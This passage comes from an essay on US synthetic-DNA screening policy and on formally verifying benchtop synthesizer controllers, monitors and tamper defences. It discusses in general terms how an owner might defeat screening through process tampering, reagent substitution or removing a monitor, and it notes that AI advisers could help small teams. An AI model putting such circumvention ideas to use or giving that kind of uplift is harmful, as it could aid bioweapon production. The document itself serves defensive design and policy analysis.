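American policy has moved from advice towards enforcement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it to voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Makers of benchtop machines were also expected to track who used them, even after resale, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). An executive order in May 2025 then told officials to revise or replace the framework, leaving its status uncertain for a year and a half.

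The replacement policy, NSTM-6, came on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, these suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screening service that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

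For benchtop machines, the policy goes further than the 2024 framework, which covered only their sale. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the machine itself must now refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited offline use allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. The machine therefore follows an allowlist, which depends on a blocklist used in screening. Engineers could specify the machine's part precisely, because it requires only a valid authorisation for each job. NIST will handle the harder part, maintaining the list of sequences of concern and testing the screening services with simulated attacks.

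The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and it applies only to new machines. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who is concerned about the many synthesizers already in use. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy these back or exchange them. In the same article, Esvelt welcomes the policy but criticises the 50-nucleotide threshold, and the biologist Drew Endy doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new duties. These gaps are serious, but a rule for new machines at least gives manufacturers a reason to build in the checks.

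Closing the funding gap would take legislation. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June and signed by scientists, security experts and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Bipartisan bills are before the Senate (S. 3741) and the House (H.R. 10197). NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier and every maker of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is, with binding rules within a year of passage.

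Britain's science department published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would set binding rules for synthesis equipment, with later regulations to fill in the details. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to American laboratories.

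## Verified control of laboratory instruments

Once an authority has approved a sequence, the synthesizer has to print that sequence and nothing else. Several stages lie between the approved file and the finished DNA, and verifying them requires different kinds of evidence.

| Stage | What has to be true | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved file | The authority signed exactly this sequence | Proof of the signature check, assuming nobody can forge a signature |
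| Controller | It sends one valve command per letter, in order | Proof about the program and the processor |
| Valve signals | Only the controller can drive the wires to the valves | Proof about the circuit design, and inspection of the machine |
| Valves and pumps | The right valve opens and delivers enough liquid | Sensors, tests and maintenance |
| Reagents | Each bottle contains what its label states | Control of the supply, and chemical measurement |
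| Product | The nucleotides attached in the order they arrived | Sequencing a sample of the DNA |

Digital proof ends at the valve signals. From the valves onwards, the evidence has to come from measurement.

Existing methods could verify the digital stages. Erbsen and colleagues have already verified a lightbulb controller from its application down to the processor that runs it. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verifies a server that changes one stored bit when it receives a network message authenticated with public-key cryptography. The theorem covers all the software on the demonstration computer, down to its machine code. Permission to print could be granted in the same way, with an authenticated message that changes a stored bit.

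### A controller with four valves

Suppose a machine has four valves, labelled A, C, G and T, and an authority has signed a sequence of *n* letters. The controller keeps a counter *i*, which starts at 0. While *i* is less than *n*, the controller opens the valve for letter *i* + 1, closes it and adds 1 to *i*. When *i* reaches *n*, the controller stops.

Let *h* be the list of valves opened so far. The specification is that *h* is always a *prefix* of the approved sequence, meaning its first few letters in order. If the sequence is GATTACA, GAT is a prefix but GTA is not.

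This statement alone is too weak for a proof by induction. If *h* were GAT but the counter had reached 5, the controller would next open the valve for the sixth letter, C, and GATC is not a prefix of the approved sequence. We can instead prove the stronger invariant that *h* consists of exactly the first *i* letters. This is true at the start, when *i* is 0 and *h* is empty. If it is true before a step, it remains true afterwards, because the controller adds letter *i* + 1 to *h* and raises the counter to match. The machine therefore follows the approved sequence at every step, however long the sequence is. As with the licence counter, a second requirement should ensure that the controller finishes the sequence.

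The proof also has to cover interruptions. If the power fails after a valve opens but before the counter changes, a controller that resumed from the old count would repeat a letter. The simplest fix is to abandon every interrupted run.

An abandoned run leaves a partly built strand. A blocklist would permit the strand, since every window in it was also in the full sequence, but an allowlist containing only the full sequence would not. The authority therefore has to decide whether approving a sequence also approves its prefixes.

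To get from this theorem to a claim about DNA, we need further assumptions:

- **Controller:** the machine runs the program in the proof, the sequence in its memory stays the same after the signature check, and nothing else can drive the valves.
- **Valves:** each valve opens when its signal is on, and only then, and delivers enough liquid. A flow sensor can check this, but then someone has to trust the sensor.
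- **Reagents:** each bottle contains the nucleotide on its label, in working condition.

Even if all of these hold, some strands will still contain errors, because nucleotides sometimes fail to attach.

*From Rocq to Metal* describes a way to organise such a controller. The proved part is a function that takes the current state and an event, such as a button press, and returns a new state and a list of actions. Trusted code detects the events and carries out the actions. This code grows only when the hardware gains new abilities, so a synthesizer could adopt more elaborate permission rules without adding trusted code. The maker could also require every program for the machine to come with a proof of certain basic properties, such as that no valve opens without an approved sequence.

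The method works in 50 kilobytes of memory. Its programs can take up to ten times as many instructions as those from an alternative compiler, but this would matter little in a machine that spends most of its time waiting for chemical reactions. Nobody has yet proved that the device executes the compiled program as the proof assumes.

### Machines that change continuously

A valve controller works in steps, but temperatures and pressures also change between them. Engineers call a machine that combines digital control with continuous change a *hybrid system*. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for such systems. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses it on a self-driving vehicle that follows waypoints. In the model, the controller makes a decision, then the vehicle moves according to differential equations, and this cycle repeats any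 number of times.

The same pattern works for a heated reaction chamber that must never exceed 70 °C. Suppose the heater warms the chamber by at most 2 °C a second, and the chamber cools when the heater is off. The controller takes a reading every half second, so the temperature can rise by at most 1 °C between readings. The controller turns the heater on only if the reading is 69 °C or lower.

The invariant is that the chamber's temperature is at most 70 °C. If a reading is 69 °C or lower, the temperature cannot pass 70 °C before the next reading. If the reading is above 69 °C, the heater is off and the chamber cools from a temperature already within the limit. The proof covers every moment between readings without predicting the exact temperature. It depends on the controller taking every reading on time, because the chamber could reach 71 °C if the controller missed one.

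KeYmaera X can also prove some invariants directly from rates of change, without solving the differential equations. For the weight on a frictionless spring, the position *x* changes at the rate *v*, and the speed *v* changes at the rate −*kx*/*m*. The energy ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² therefore changes at the rate

*mv* × (−*kx*/*m*) + *kx* × *v* = 0

so it stays constant, and the weight stays within its bound.

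Chemical reactions are harder to verify because many quantities affect each other and there may be no such simple invariant. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) lets an untrusted program do the difficult calculations and produce a proof, which KeYmaera X then checks, as in proof-carrying code. One of the test problems is a model of enzyme activity with seven variables. The task is to prove that one variable stays below 4.5 for 20 units of time if each starting value is known to within 0.05, or below 5 if each is known only to within 0.1. Verifying a real synthesizer this way would first require a model of its chemistry.

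### Checking the model while the machine runs

The heater proof applies to the real chamber only if the chamber behaves like the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) combines the proof with a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks whether the machine's behaviour still fits the verified model. In the heater example, the monitor would compare each temperature reading with the previous one. If the temperature had risen by more than 1 °C in half a second, the model would be wrong, perhaps because someone had fitted a stronger heater, and the monitor would switch the heater off.

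The monitor can react only after the temperature has changed. The chamber might go from 69 °C to 70.5 °C before the next reading, so the limit in the proof should be some way below the temperature that does damage. The monitor also cannot detect problems that its sensors do not measure, such as a spoiled reagent.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to the programs that run on the machine. They generated both the controller and its monitors from a verified model, used three theorem provers to check the chain from model to program, and tested the result on ordinary robotics hardware. The machine's safety then depends on how accurately the model describes its physical surroundings, which the monitors check during operation. This is better than leaving the model's accuracy unchecked, as long as the sensor readings are correct and the machine has a safe way to stop.

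### A neutron beam that follows a prescription

The neutron-beam machine that the University of Washington Medical Center uses to treat some cancers is a close precedent for the valve controller. Jacky, Risler and colleagues (2001) state its main safety rule in *A Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine*: the beam may be on only while the machine's settings match a stored prescription that the operator has selected and approved. They wrote much of the detailed specification in mathematical notation. They also kept many safety functions in hard-wired circuits, so the beam goes off if the controlling computer crashes. At least two computers must cooperate to start anything hazardous, but any one of them can make the equipment safe.

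Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, examined a later version of the control software. They wanted to show that the beam turns off whenever a setting leaves its prescribed range, unless the operator has overridden the check. They built a model of the whole system and attached separate evidence for each part:

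- An automatic prover checked that the control software orders a shutdown after any out-of-range reading.
- Another program analysed the logic that passes this order to the safety relays.
- Experts reviewed the relays, the network, the older embedded computers and the moving parts.

The check of the whole system covered runs of up to ten events, which was enough for every known treatment scenario but is not a proof for longer runs. The complete analysis took less than an hour.

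It exposed a fault in the code that compared angles. The code treated any two angles equally far from 180° as the same, so it would have accepted a beam at 200° when the prescribed angle was 160°. The hospital's engineers had already found this fault during the first production run, but they had not known that some of the software worked only because of an error in a library. If they had installed a corrected version, the beam might have failed to turn off.

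The first model of the system also omitted the assumption that the network loses no messages. Pernsteiner and colleagues had to add it after the tool found a run in which the network lost a message and the beam stayed on. Jacky and colleagues had written that safety in the earlier version never depended on a message arriving. This supports Omohundro's view that engineers should model the levels of a system together. But the argument still relied on expert judgement for most of the physical equipment.

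Infusion pumps deliver drugs at a controlled rate, and some let patients give themselves painkillers. The US Food and Drug Administration supplied a reference model and safety requirements for this type. By 2011 researchers had checked the model against the requirements, generated code from it and run the code on a real pump. They tested the code against the model but did not prove that the two matched.

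### Types for chemicals

Small laboratory chips already run programs that move and mix droplets of liquid. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2021) presents a programming language for these chips that rejects programs that might mix incompatible chemicals. Its type system gives each liquid a type based on a scheme in which two US agencies sorted 9,800 chemicals into 68 groups by how they react.

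The compiler uses a table of what each pair of groups can produce. If any combination of chemicals from two groups is incompatible, it does not allow those groups to be mixed. Otherwise, the mixture's type includes every group that might result and the original two, because some of each liquid may remain unreacted. For example, the type of an acid mixed with a base still includes the acid group. The language also treats a liquid as used up once the program has mixed it, so a later step cannot use it again.

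Ott and colleagues proved that a program which passes these checks never reaches a forbidden mixing step. In tests, the system rejected programs describing five real incidents and accepted 14 procedures known to be safe. These are good results for a small test, but the proof depends on the table, and the types leave out temperature, acidity, volume and concentration, any of which can change whether a reaction is dangerous. Because scientists sometimes need hazardous reactions, *BioScript* also lets the programmer override a refusal.

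Another kind of check compares the chip's low-level commands with the procedure they should carry out, much as equivalence checking compares gates with RTL. *A Framework for Automated Correctness Checking of Biochemical Protocol Realizations* (2022) describes a method that takes as input the procedure, the chip's layout and the commands that move the droplets. The method either confirms that the commands carry out the procedure within the design rules or gives a counterexample. It would catch errors introduced by a faulty compiler, but it would not detect a droplet sticking to the surface.

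*Experimental Biological Protocols with Formal Semantics* (Abate, Cardelli and colleagues, 2017) includes the chemistry in its model. It gives laboratory procedures a precise mathematical meaning as hybrid systems, in one version with random variation. When an experiment disagrees with a theory, this can help scientists work out whether the theory or the procedure was at fault. It also lets them prove an upper bound on the probability of a bad result, which suits chemistry better than a claim about every strand.

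### When the owner is the adversary

A hospital wants its neutron machine to follow the prescription, so an override is a sensible feature. The owner of a synthesizer, however, may want to defeat the rule, and can work on the machine alone for as long as necessary. The adversary model therefore has to include someone who can open the casing, replace parts and make many attempts. The owner might try to violate any of the assumptions behind the four-valve theorem.

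Three reports from a 2026 hackathon run with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, make early proposals for defending synthesizers, but none presents a finished, secured synthesizer. The most complete design, in *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026), reuses parts planned for AI chips, including a guarantee processor beside the machine's own controller.

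For each job, the guarantee processor would get evidence that the sequence passed screening, then send a regulator this evidence, a new random number and the machine's identity. It would let the controller start only after receiving a valid signature. It would also recompute the fingerprint of the sequence about to be printed and compare it with the approved one. Otherwise, the owner could get approval for one sequence and print another. A laboratory without an internet connection could store a few approvals in advance, each with an expiry date and valid for only one sequence.

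This part of the design is digital, so the methods used for the licence counter would suit it. The harder problem is *process tampering*, in which someone interferes with the physical process so that the machine makes something other than what the controller ordered. This can happen even when the file, signature and program are all genuine and the prefix theorem holds for the commands. Srimokla and Petrie note that AI chips have no direct equivalent of this threat.

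Several partial defences have been proposed. Sealed channels inside a tamper-evident enclosure would make the liquids harder to reach. Flow and pressure sensors would compare each delivery with a schedule fixed before the run, and would sign their readings so that nobody could alter them unnoticed on the way. If a reading did not match, the guarantee processor would stop the run and could destroy the unfinished product.

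Each reagent cartridge would carry a chip that proves who made it and counts how often the machine has used it. The chip can't authenticate the liquid inside, so the design also measures how the liquid absorbs or scatters light. Each sensor makes one of the theorem's assumptions more plausible but does not prove it. One could prove that the machine stops whenever a reading is wrong, but this leaves open whether every kind of tampering produces a wrong reading. The same detection problem arises for circuits, and here it also covers pumps and chemicals.

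Authenticated cartridges might be the easiest part to introduce. *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Rossa, 2026), an unfinished draft, examines machines designed to make strands of at least 1,500 base pairs with little work by the user. All of them appear to depend on their makers' own reagents. None of the makers publicly documents cryptographic authentication, though some may have protections they do not advertise. Rossa estimates that a suitable chip would cost a few dollars per cartridge, and argues that makers would recover some of this because customers could no longer buy unofficial refills. The estimate is based on other industries, such as printer cartridges, and nobody has tested it on synthesizers.

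### A monitor that can only stop the machine

Noon and Oualline built a separate device that monitors a DNA synthesizer's valve signals and infers which sequence it is making (*Bypassing Current Biosecurity Screens with AI Designed Proteins*). If a small neural network classifies the unfinished sequence as dangerous, the device stops the run. They have tested it only on an electronic emulator of an older synthesizer, which uses different voltages from a real machine, and not during actual DNA synthesis.

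The monitor can interrupt synthesis but cannot direct it. This is easy to prove for a circuit in which each valve receives the output of an AND gate whose inputs are the controller's command and the monitor's permission. The output can be 1 only when both inputs are 1, so even a hacked monitor cannot open a valve that the controller has left closed, though it can still ruin experiments by stopping them.

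The classifier has no such proof. A simpler monitor could compare each valve signal with the signed sequence and stop at the first difference. Its program would be small enough to verify, and it would detect a compromised controller without having to classify DNA as dangerous or safe. The two monitors could work together, since the classifier might detect a hazard that the authority approved by mistake.

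Both kinds work best against a remote attacker who has taken over the controller. Noon and Oualline acknowledge that someone at the machine could remove their device. Building the monitor into the valve electronics would make it harder to remove, but any monitor that reads only valve signals would miss a change to the liquids further along.

### A state could build its own machine

Some critics of these protections argue that a government could reverse-engineer a synthesizer and build another without the checks. The designers largely agree, and Srimokla and Petrie exclude well-resourced states from their adversary model, along with anyone who builds a synthesizer from scratch. They aim to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams with access to a workshop, whom they consider the most likely to misuse a machine.

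Defenders of the approach reply that a protection can be worthwhile even if a state can defeat it. If misusing a machine requires an ordinary laboratory worker to dismantle it instead of typing in a sequence, fewer people will be able to do it, and colleagues are more likely to notice. This is a good reason to add the checks, but it is a much weaker claim than that of Tegmark and Omohundro, who wanted machines that no adversary could misuse, however intelligent.

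AI may also narrow the gap between what a state and a small team can do. A good AI adviser could give a few people knowledge that once required a large laboratory, although they would still need parts, reagents and practical skill. Designers who claim their machine resists "mid-resource" attackers should therefore test it against people using the best available AI, and repeat the tests as AI improves.
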